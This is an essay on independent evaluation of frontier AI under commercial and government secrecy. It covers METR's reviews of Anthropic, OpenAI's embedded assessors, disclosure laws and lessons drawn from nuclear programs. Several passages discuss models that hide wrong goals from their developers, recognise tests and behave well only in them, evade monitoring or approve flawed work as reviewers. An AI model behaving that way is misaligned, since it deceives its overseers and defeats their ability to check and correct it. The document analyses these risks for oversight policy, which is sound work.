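Six employees of the independent evaluator METR are working inside Anthropic, and the company cannot veto what they publish, according to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026). It can still require them to redact certain sensitive findings, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic also works with the biosecurity group SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture, but its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

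OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements on 16 November with four organizations: Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. They publish independently within an agreed scope, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication. In September, OpenAI had listed time to fix problems before publication among its principles for assessors, as Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*. A delay makes sense when a report describes a flaw that somebody could exploit, but less sense when the finding is that a risk estimate is wrong, since nobody can exploit that.

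Two of the four published their terms in some detail. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) covers a four-month project on whether models try to undermine their developers' control. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* covers a six-week check, starting in December, of OpenAI's own tests for deception and similar behavior.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
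|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Employee-like, for six people | Selected models and records, for six people | A handful of models and selected tests |
| What the company can keep out of the report | Sensitive non-public information | Confidential information, but not a finding simply because it is unfavorable | Non-public information, and every result on models used only internally |
| What the evaluators can say about the limits | Whether findings depended on redacted material | How redactions affect the conclusions | Which requests for access OpenAI refused |

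Transluce will examine at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but it has agreed not to publish anything it finds there. Its published findings will therefore cover only models the public can already use. The full findings will go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which can also hear disputes about redactions and access.

Of the other two, METR will start with misbehavior in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding it for succeeding at tasks. Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of models, will report mainly to OpenAI's own researchers. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) thought this arrangement looked a lot like contract work. He welcomed the choice of all four, but did not think the program kept Altman's promise. Transluce itself wrote that its access is not comparable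 to an employee's.

The rules on talking to staff may be the most important restriction. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, the founder of a safety research group, as saying that only two of the four organizations seemed to be allowed to talk to employees at all. None can read OpenAI's internal messages. If an employee whom OpenAI has not approved in advance contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Apollo can publish what employees say only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it some other way, though it can report that OpenAI declined to confirm something.

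Von Arx told NPR that employees "help you find your blind spots". Segrè's visit to Oak Ridge supports her point, because he could not have known beforehand which document to request. OpenAI replied that no standards for such programs exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships. It also said that assessors can ask to speak to people not on the approved list.

### A survey of sixteen people

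METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports give the best idea of how useful this access is. Anthropic's February 2026 report argued that there was very little risk of its model Claude Opus 4.6, or a weaker model, causing a catastrophe by automating scientific research. If a model could do AI research by itself, for instance, its successors might improve faster than anyone could make them safe. Anthropic's usual tests could no longer settle the question because Opus 4.6 did too well on them, so the company relied mostly on a survey of 16 employees.

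The survey's main question was whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools. Anthropic reported that none of the 16 employees surveyed thought it could. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found several faults in this evidence. The lowest available answer was "unlikely", which the form defined as a chance below 50%. An employee who thought the chance was 40% would have given the same answer as one who thought it was 1%, so a unanimous result could not show that the risk was very low.

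Five of the sixteen employees had at first given a higher answer, and Anthropic asked only those five what they had meant. METR saw no sign of strong pressure, but it had only summaries of the conversations, and people may be reluctant to tell their employer twice that its model is dangerous. Anthropic also told METR that one of the five had never directly answered the question, so the accurate result was fifteen answers below 50% and one missing. METR expected Anthropic to correct its report.

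Anyone could have found some of these faults, since the system card mentioned the five employees. The wording of the survey and the missing answer were not public, so only a reviewer with access could have found them. METR also objected to a gap in the reasoning that could be noticed without inside knowledge. Ruling out full automation does not rule out a model that speeds up research enormously while people still choose the direction of the research.

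METR still agreed that the risk was very low, mainly because of evidence from outside the company. This included METR's own tests and months of public use with no credible report of the model automating a dangerous field of research. In Ord and colleagues' terms, METR accepted the conclusion but lowered its confidence that the argument was sound. METR would not have had the evidence from public use if only Anthropic's staff could use the model.

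METR's other reviews were milder. In October 2025, for its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR read both the redacted and full drafts of a report on whether Claude models might sabotage people's work, and received further evidence on request. The following March, METR (2026) reviewed the equivalent report on Opus 4.6 and thought Anthropic had generally presented the evidence clearly.

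Outsiders have also examined OpenAI's monitoring of its agents. *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (METR, October 2026) reports that they found gaps in it.

### Twice as fast

METR's most important finding so far is its estimate of how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's own research. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR staff worked at the company from 12 August to 29 October 2026, held about fifteen interviews and took no payment. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not have been surprised by a figure as low as 1.3 times or as high as 3 times. They guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the speed-up.

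Readers have to take much of AI developers' risk assessment on trust. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the evaluators wrote that they could share their main conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence they found most informative. Anthropic's stated aim was to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR listed which important evidence it could and could not discuss, and warned that much of the withheld evidence could be interpreted in more than one way.

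The redactions are a problem because the evidence is ambiguous. If it had only one plausible reading, a competent reviewer's word might be enough. But other experts might well interpret it differently, and the redactions keep them from examining it.

The public had seen more of the reviewers' work when the reviewers had weaker publication rights. For the review of the February report, Anthropic had a general right to veto publication, but it redacted nothing. By the autumn it had given up the veto but redacted heavily, probably because the later work dealt with commercial secrets and the earlier work mostly dealt with a survey. Still, this suggests that the right to publish is weaker than it sounds if the company can decide what counts as confidential.

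The public and private versions of Anthropic's August risk report also differed on how much AI was speeding up the company's research. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares them using METR's account. The public version stated that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version gave a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the company's own indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

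The public sentence fairly stated Anthropic's best guess but left out the doubt, much as the unclassified version of the 2002 estimate on Iraq's weapons left out the analysts' reservations. That doubt mattered. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the company's models in mid-July had been low, but also considered it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold Anthropic had set as an early warning.

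On 27 November, Liam Byrne, who chairs the UK House of Commons committee on business and science, asked Anthropic for the unredacted report. The company's head of UK and Ireland refused in a letter of 4 December, *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic* (White, 2026), because the redacted material was commercially sensitive. She broadly agreed with METR's conclusions and accepted that the redactions make it "hard for others to verify METR's work".

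Byrne (2026) answered the same day, in a letter with the same title. He accepted that a company might have good reason not to publish the material, but argued that this was no reason to withhold it from a committee that would read it in confidence. He asked for a confidential copy by 11 December. His argument is hard to fault. The risk of a leak to competitors is real, but it depends on how many people see the evidence, and Anthropic had already shown it to METR.

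### How independent are the evaluators?

Some critics think outside review has more fundamental problems than redactions. Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is not a meaningful check, because it has few staff and Anthropic can revoke whatever authority METR has. METR has disclosed that some of its people have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. It also works from a research center that hosts some of those employees. Gyges points out that an accountant with such ties would normally have to withdraw from an audit.

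METR's account of the four-company exercise gives this some support. METR wrote that it depends on good working relationships with the companies, and that this had affected its judgment about which redactions to resist. It had sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor very relevant, and had tried not to invite comparisons between the companies.

Few reviewers of secret work have been this candid about their own compromises, and METR's published criticism of the February report was tough. Qualified people are also scarce, as they were with nuclear weapons. Irene Solaiman, the policy chief at Hugging Face, said in EconoTimes that expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access. Outsiders cannot repeat a test on a model they cannot access. So far, AI companies have done more to meet the first conditions for useful cleared review, such as letting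 competent people see the data, than the later ones, such as letting them publish it.

### Secrets held by governments

Some tests of AI models are secret even from the company that built the model. The NNSA, the US nuclear weapons agency, has tested Claude models for nuclear risks. Anthropic wrote in the May 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 that it does not publish the results, and that the agency gives it only high-level measurements and guidance to protect nuclear secrets. This is probably unavoidable, but it leaves Anthropic's engineers building a safeguard without knowing all the reasons for it, much like the staff at Oak Ridge before Feynman's visit.

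Secrecy about the rules for government testing is harder to justify. In June 2026 an executive order called for a voluntary framework that would give the US government access to the most capable models up to 30 days before release. That month the Commerce Department also used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models for nearly three weeks. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Lawfare, October 2026) described the result as licensing in practice, although the order disclaims any licensing requirement.

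As of early November, the Trump administration was refusing to release information about its AI testing framework (The Information, *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*, November 2026). Particular test questions may need to stay secret, since a list of dangerous questions could help someone misuse a model. It is much less clear why the government would need to hide which risks it tests for or what result would delay a model's release. Without that information, outsiders cannot tell whether a model that passed faced a demanding test.

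The strongest recent case for withholding information came on 5 December. In their *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (December 2026), the two companies disclosed that each had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. They told the US government first, and they did not name the algorithms or reveal the methods. They said that the public faced no immediate threat and that the newer American standards, designed to withstand quantum computers, were unaffected.

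Publishing the methods could have helped attackers before anyone had time to replace the affected systems. The Record reported in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* (December 2026) that Britain's cybersecurity agency, which the Americans had briefed, confirmed that the discovery was new and valid and also saw no immediate threat. Agreement among two companies and a foreign government's specialists is decent evidence. Still, the public learned what these unreleased models could do only because the companies decided to announce it.

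### What the law makes companies disclose

California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, covers internal deployment more fully than earlier company promises did. Its strictest requirements apply to developers that train very large models and have more than $500 million in annual revenue. These developers must publish a safety framework that covers the risks of internal use. With each new model, they must also publish a report that summarizes their assessments of catastrophic risk and the role of outside evaluators. They must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months.

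The public cannot read those summaries, because SB 53 exempts them from California's public records law. The law also exempts reports of serious safety incidents, which companies must file within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. In the documents they do publish, companies can redact whatever is necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must describe what kind of information they removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted version for five years.

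New York's RAISE Act follows the California law closely and is due to take effect on 1 January 2027. It gives companies only 72 hours to report a safety incident and allows similar redactions.

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is voluntary, but companies that sign it can use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Signatories give the European Commission's AI Office their safety framework and a detailed report on each of their most capable models by the time the model goes on the market. The office sees these model reports without redactions, unless national security laws that apply to the company require some. The public may get a summary, from which companies can remove commercially sensitive details and anything that would weaken their safeguards. The code also calls for independent outside evaluation of the models, with exceptions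 for models similar to ones already shown to be safe and for companies that cannot find a qualified evaluator.

An employee who thinks a risk estimate is wrong may be the only person able to report it. SB 53 forbids developers to punish employees who report a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk, and it requires large developers to provide an anonymous internal channel for such reports. The protection covers only employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of serious incidents, and only disclosures to the state attorney general, federal authorities or certain people inside the company. An engineer on another team, or a safety researcher who went to a newspaper, would have to rely on other laws. The RAISE Act has no whistleblower section. Companies that sign the EU code promise not to retaliate against staff who take concerns about these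 risks to the authorities, and to remind staff of the company's whistleblower policy every year.

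## Which nuclear lessons apply to a secret AI project?

The disclosure rules in California, New York and the European Union are mostly written for companies that build a model and then sell it. A secret AI project might never sell anything. It could be a classified government effort, or a company could keep its most capable systems for its own staff. Either way, a small group of insiders would decide whether the system was safe, as happened with the bombs at Los Alamos.

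### From forecast to secret rules

In 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, predicted that by 2027 or 2028 the US government would be running some kind of project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which usually means AI that can do any mental work at least as well as people can. In *The Project*, a chapter of his essay series *Situational Awareness*, he imagined a few hundred researchers moving to a secure site. He thought the leading companies would merge more or less voluntarily and then work for the government roughly as Boeing works for the Pentagon.

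This hasn't happened, but Aschenbrenner's deadline has not passed yet. *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, a check of his forecasts as of May 2026, found no merger and no such government project under the Defense Production Act, which gives the government powers over private industry.

American officials often compare AI programs to the Manhattan Project. *The Manhattan Project Mindset* (Gibbons, 2026) notes that a congressional commission on China called in 2024 for a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire advanced AI, and that the energy secretary later called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2". Officials also compare the Genesis Mission, launched in November 2025, to the wartime project, but it is an open competition for research that uses AI in science. The Energy Department chose 278 projects from more than 5,000 applications in July 2026, and universities lead most of them, according to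 *美国正式启动创世纪计划* (2026), an article on the Chinese technology site 虎嗅网.

Government secrecy about AI has so far grown mainly around testing. The executive order of June 2026 told security agencies to build a classified test of models' hacking abilities (Reddy, *A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI*). In August the White House finalized its framework for reviewing unreleased models but did not publish it (CBS News, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*). The big companies have read the rules, but most open-source developers got no preview (Stan, *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, 2026). A nonprofit sued for the documents, and in October the government withheld all 30 records it had found, including the seven-page framework itself (Bot Mutiny, *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records*, 2026).

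The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* (2026) calls this trend "soft nationalization". The companies stay private, but the government learns what they are building, then gains a say in what they release, and eventually has models developed for it in secure facilities. Full public ownership need not be secret. *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* (2026) proposes turning the companies into national laboratories under democratic control if they fail.

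A company can also keep secrets without government help. Daniel Kokotajlo, another former OpenAI researcher, guessed in 2025 that companies typically had a new capability for three to nine months before they announced it. He expected the gap to grow once AI could do much of a company's research, because its leaders would fear a public backlash, faster competitors and being shut down.

### Why a few dozen people might get it wrong

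Kokotajlo, who founded the research group AI Futures Project, made these predictions in *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical*. He argues first that few people would see the evidence. If a company or government built AGI in secret, perhaps a few dozen people would have to work out whether it could be trusted. Oak Ridge shows what can go wrong when secrecy keeps out the people who know the missing fact. But a small group can be enough, as when about eight people at Berkeley dealt correctly with the fear that a bomb would ignite the atmosphere. Kokotajlo mentions that case but expects arguments about AGI to involve fewer calculations and more speculation.

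An equally small group would decide which warnings to take seriously. Kokotajlo expects it to be the company's leaders and a few people from the White House, who would hesitate to consult many outside experts because each one might leak. He is probably too pessimistic about governments in general, since American agencies have given cleared scientists access to weapon secrets for decades. But JASON took more than two years to review the aging of plutonium, and a hurried AI project might not wait that long for a review.

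He also expects the people in charge to believe what suits them, because they will have approved the safety methods and will not want to think they have been taking huge risks. The laboratory evidence for groupthink is too weak to prove this. Selection may matter more, because people who think a project is reckless tend to stay away or leave. Kokotajlo himself left OpenAI in 2024 after losing confidence that it would behave responsibly.

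A project with rivals risks falling behind if it delays. In one of Kokotajlo's examples, the project could retrain its system so that people could monitor its reasoning, but this would take time and money and produce a less powerful system. The retraining might not even work, and the system seems to be behaving well. A tired committee could easily decide to carry on. However, an open project with a close competitor would face the same pressure, so this part of the argument is more about racing than secrecy. Secrecy excludes the public from the decision, though they would share the risk and might prefer to wait.

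Finally, some faults in AI may be harder to find than most because the system itself hides them. A system that has acquired the wrong goals, and understands that its developers would correct them, has a reason to do this. Kokotajlo thinks that a single failure of this kind could be catastrophic once AI is more capable than people and has wide access to computers.

He concludes that the most likely result is a superhuman system that its makers wrongly believe to be safe. This goes well beyond what the nuclear cases can support, and he admits he is not confident. Because he published the argument, any reader can see the mistake in his rough probabilities for the possible outcomes, which add up to only 95% and cover seven types although he describes six.

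### What the locks are for

Aschenbrenner wanted a government project largely to prevent the theft of AI models. A trained model consists of a very large set of numbers, called its *weights*. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough computers can run the model without its maker's safeguards. He argued that private companies could not protect their weights from a determined Chinese intelligence effort. Protecting them would take strict vetting, constant monitoring of staff, and work in secure rooms.

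He presented this as a safety measure too. A project that is well ahead can stop for three months when its safety tests look ambiguous without falling behind, but it loses that lead if a rival steals its weights. Gibbons adds that much of the harm from a released AI model would come later, when people misuse it, and a project that releases nothing avoids that danger. A government can also contribute secret knowledge of its own. OpenAI's *A blueprint for a federal framework* (2026) acknowledges that no private firm can replicate the government's access to classified intelligence.

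But secrecy might exclude critics without stopping spies. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) warns that foreign powers have probably penetrated the AI companies already. A national project would also need equipment from supply chains that China could have tampered with, and replacing those supply chains would take years. Kokotajlo notes that the Manhattan Project kept its secret from Congress but not from the Soviet Union. Aschenbrenner does not want to repeat that either, and suggests having the Senate confirm the project's key officials.

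Critics also think his forecast could help bring about the race it describes. *Against Aschenbrenner* argues that treating AI as a matter of national survival makes a dangerous contest more likely, and *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) predicts that such a contest would increase secrecy and make public debate about the risks harder. Even if the critics are right, nobody should publish the weights of a model that could help someone build a biological weapon. There is a strong case for keeping weights and certain technical methods secret, but a much weaker one for withholding the argument that a system is safe.

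### Openness cuts both ways

The philosopher Nick Bostrom had already separated these kinds of openness in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017). He worried most about publishing code and algorithms, because this would bring competitors closer together. Suppose the leading project is eight months ahead and needs six months to finish its control methods. It can stop, do the work and still be first. If publication has cut its lead to three months, stopping means letting someone else win, possibly someone less careful. The same goes for using a safety method that makes the system slower.

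Openness also lets outsiders work on safety, though the same outsiders can work on making AI more powerful. Bostrom thought safety would gain more, since developers can fool themselves about safety more easily than about ability. They will quickly notice if a model cannot write working programs, but a model that would disobey only in rare circumstances may look fine for months. This argument about feedback is better than his appeal to groupthink, and it fits the good record of the Canadian intelligence analysts, who soon learned whether they had been right.

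Bostrom called openness about safety techniques "unambiguously good", provided it did not reveal too much else. He was less sure about announcing what a system can do, because such announcements help society prepare but may also make rivals hurry.

Kokotajlo used to oppose openness for that reason. He changed his mind because he now thinks that rivals will race about as hard as they can regardless of what anyone announces, and that the Chinese government will find out anyway. This argument is more convincing for a state with a large spy service than for a smaller American competitor, which might learn a good deal from an announcement.

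### How AI differs from the bomb

Nuclear assessors could rely on tested physics. Kokotajlo compares AI unfavorably even with rocketry, where engineers know the laws of motion and run detailed simulations but still lose rockets. No comparable laws connect how developers train a large model with the goals it ends up having. This is a further reason to doubt a secret estimate, because the argument behind it is more likely to be wrong. Openness is also less likely to correct the error, since there may be nobody who knows the answer, whereas at Oak Ridge the missing fact was common knowledge at another site. Openness would still allow more critics to look for the answer.

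An AI model is far easier to test than a nuclear weapon. The United States fired Bravo once, but a developer can run a model thousands of times and let a reviewer repeat the tests. The nuclear lesson therefore applies less strongly to ordinary faults, because a closed team can find them quickly and cheaply on its own.

The advantage shrinks if the model can tell when it is being tested. A model that misbehaves in 1 of every 100 tasks has practically no chance of getting through 3,000 tests without being caught. But if it recognizes 99% of the tests and behaves well in those, it misbehaves in only 1 test in 10,000, and its chance of a perfect record over 3,000 tests is about 74%. Uranium behaves the same whether or not it is being inspected. The nuclear lesson is stronger for this kind of danger, because a secret project also lacks the evidence that a released model produces when many people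 use it for real work.

AI also changes faster than nuclear weapons did, which weakens the case for open review. Critics took years to correct the American collider's safety case and the reactor study. If criticism of an AI project took that long, the developer would already be several models further on. Some of the criticism would still be useful, because developers tend to reuse the form of a safety argument for the next model.

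Commercial secrecy is looser than classification, so the nuclear lesson is somewhat weaker for a company. Its researchers can resign and take what they know to a competitor, and a legislature can order it to disclose information. But Anthropic could refuse to show a British parliamentary committee its unredacted report, whereas Congress could send Drell's panel to examine warheads. The worst arrangement may be the mixture of commercial secrecy and classification now developing in Washington. In *Trump signs executive order for AI testing*, one critic of the June order objected that the government was classifying details of the review when most staff at the AI companies have no clearance. Engineers would then have to satisfy a test without knowing the reasons for it.

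The largest difference may be that AI models now do part of the assessing. They could help in a compartmented project, where a director might let one model read every team's files and look for warning signs that no single person could piece together. Models can also check a long argument many times for very little money.

If a hundred copies of one model review a project's work, they all have the same blind spot. Bostrom made a similar point about relying on several AI systems to restrain each other, since systems built from one template may all contain the same flaw. If the reviewing model also has the wrong goals, it may have a reason to approve. On balance, this strengthens the nuclear lesson, at least for a project that uses only its own models. Models from another developer, or people who have not already read the model's verdict, would make better reviewers.

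### A reported risk of one in ten thousand

Suppose a secret government project is about to let a new model run most of its research. The project's forty-person safety team reports a 1 in 10,000 chance that the model will escape control and cause a catastrophe. The director is not a specialist and can show the report only to people with a clearance.

She should start by asking about the data. Did the team read complete records of what the model did, or summaries written by another team or by the model itself? Did the tests resemble the work the model will do, and has it ever behaved as if it recognized a test? She should also ask what result would have made the team report a higher number, because if nobody can name one, she has learned very little from the tests.

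The reviewers found no serious flaw in the report, and how much that is worth depends on how many flaws they usually find. She can measure this by planting errors in a similar document. Suppose that 30% of such safety arguments are seriously flawed before review, and that the chance of catastrophe is 1 in 100 if the argument is flawed. If reviewers miss a share *m* of serious flaws and report none, the chance that a flaw remains is

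0.3*m* / (0.3*m* + 0.7)

Combining this with the two risks, as Ord and colleagues recommend, gives her the overall chance of catastrophe.

| Review that found no flaw | Chance that a flaw remains | Overall risk |
|---|---|---|
| No review at all | 30% | 1 in 330 |
| Reviewers who catch 3 flaws in 10 | 23% | 1 in 420 |
| Reviewers who catch 8 flaws in 10 | 8% | 1 in 1,100 |

Reviewers who catch 3 flaws in 10, about as many as the *BMJ*'s reviewers caught, are barely better than no review. Even the good reviewers leave the risk almost nine times higher than the team's figure. These inputs are invented, and the result depends heavily on the assumption that the risk is 1 in 100 if the argument is flawed. If that risk were only 1 in 10,000, the quality of the review would make no difference.

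Dissent can matter even more. In *Big Bang, Low Bar*, Price (2023) recalls the space shuttle *Challenger*, which exploded in January 1986. The evening before, engineers at the company that made its boosters argued for hours that the seals were unsafe in the cold. Their managers agreed at first, then overruled them after NASA officials objected. NASA's management had aimed for a 1 in 100,000 risk of losing a shuttle, while engineers whom Feynman surveyed put the risk at about 1 in 100. Someone who was 90% sure that the managers were right should still have expected a risk of about 1 in 1,000, because a 10% chance of a 1 in 100 risk is already 1 in 1,000.

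If two of the forty disagree, the director should hear them herself, without their supervisor. She should ask whether they can describe how the disaster would happen and whether they have seen something the others have not. A written answer that deals with their objection should raise her confidence in the report. If nobody disagrees, she should find out whether people gave their estimates privately before the first meeting, and whether anyone has recently resigned or moved to another team.

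Price also thinks that people who call a catastrophic risk negligible should carry the heavier burden of proof, because wrongly dismissing it does far more harm than wrongly worrying. He suggests the accident rate of commercial flights, about 1 in 10 million, as a very crude upper limit for a threat to humanity. The team's own figure is a thousand times higher.

The director will probably hear that she cannot wait because a rival is close behind. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* warns that officials might accept even a double-digit risk of losing control if falling behind seemed worse. But the claim about the rival is also a secret estimate, and it may rest on a source no better than Curveball. She should ask the same questions about it before she acts on it.

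### What a secret project could publish

Few people want complete openness. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019) says it is rarely called for and accepts that developers should withhold private data and systems that are easy to misuse. Kokotajlo's proposals also keep model weights private. He wants companies to promise not to build AGI in secret and, once their models reach certain scores, to publish how capable their best internal systems are. Companies would also keep a public safety case up to date, give at least 10,000 outside researchers monitored access to internal models, and let employees criticize the safety case publicly without asking permission.

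Publishing the safety case has the strongest support from the nuclear and collider records, where outsiders corrected published arguments without access to secrets. An AI safety case is harder to publish in full, because a detailed description of how a project monitors its models would help people, or the models, evade the monitoring. The project could omit those details and still publish its assumptions, main test results and staff objections. Without the test results, outsiders could check only whether the reasoning is consistent.

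Sharing incident reports would probably do the most good for the least risk. Soviet reactor managers and Sandia's engineers both needed fuller reports than they got. An AI project could repair a fault first, then publish a description of what went wrong and how people noticed. If that is too sensitive to publish, the project could send the report to every other project that runs similar models. Spies would learn mostly about failures from these reports, and that would do little to help them build a better system.

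Evaluators' conclusions are the easiest thing to publish, but they are also the most easily overrated. Readers could do little with the conclusion of METR's report on Anthropic's research speed because most of the evidence was missing. A useful summary would at least include the evaluators' range of estimates, what they could not see, and any minority view. The American government may be moving toward less disclosure. It reportedly told the Commerce Department's AI evaluators to stop publishing reports on what leading models can do (Hsiao, 2026, *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push*).

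Giving 10,000 researchers access would produce new evidence, which the other measures mostly do not. Kokotajlo estimates that his proposals would put 10 to 1,000 times more brainpower on the problem. But a group that large would almost certainly include spies, and rivals can learn from a model's answers without seeing its weights. That may be an acceptable risk for a company whose model is only somewhat ahead of those on sale. A project whose model can find weaknesses in the internet's cryptography would have to limit access to far fewer people and let someone outside the project choose them.

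Employees who speak publicly do a company little harm beyond embarrassment, as long as they keep technical secrets. In a classified project, the same statements could be a crime, and Kokotajlo expects a president who had backed the project to see a whistleblower as a traitor. Staff there would need another way to be heard, such as the right to take their objections to a cleared committee of Congress without telling the project's leaders first.
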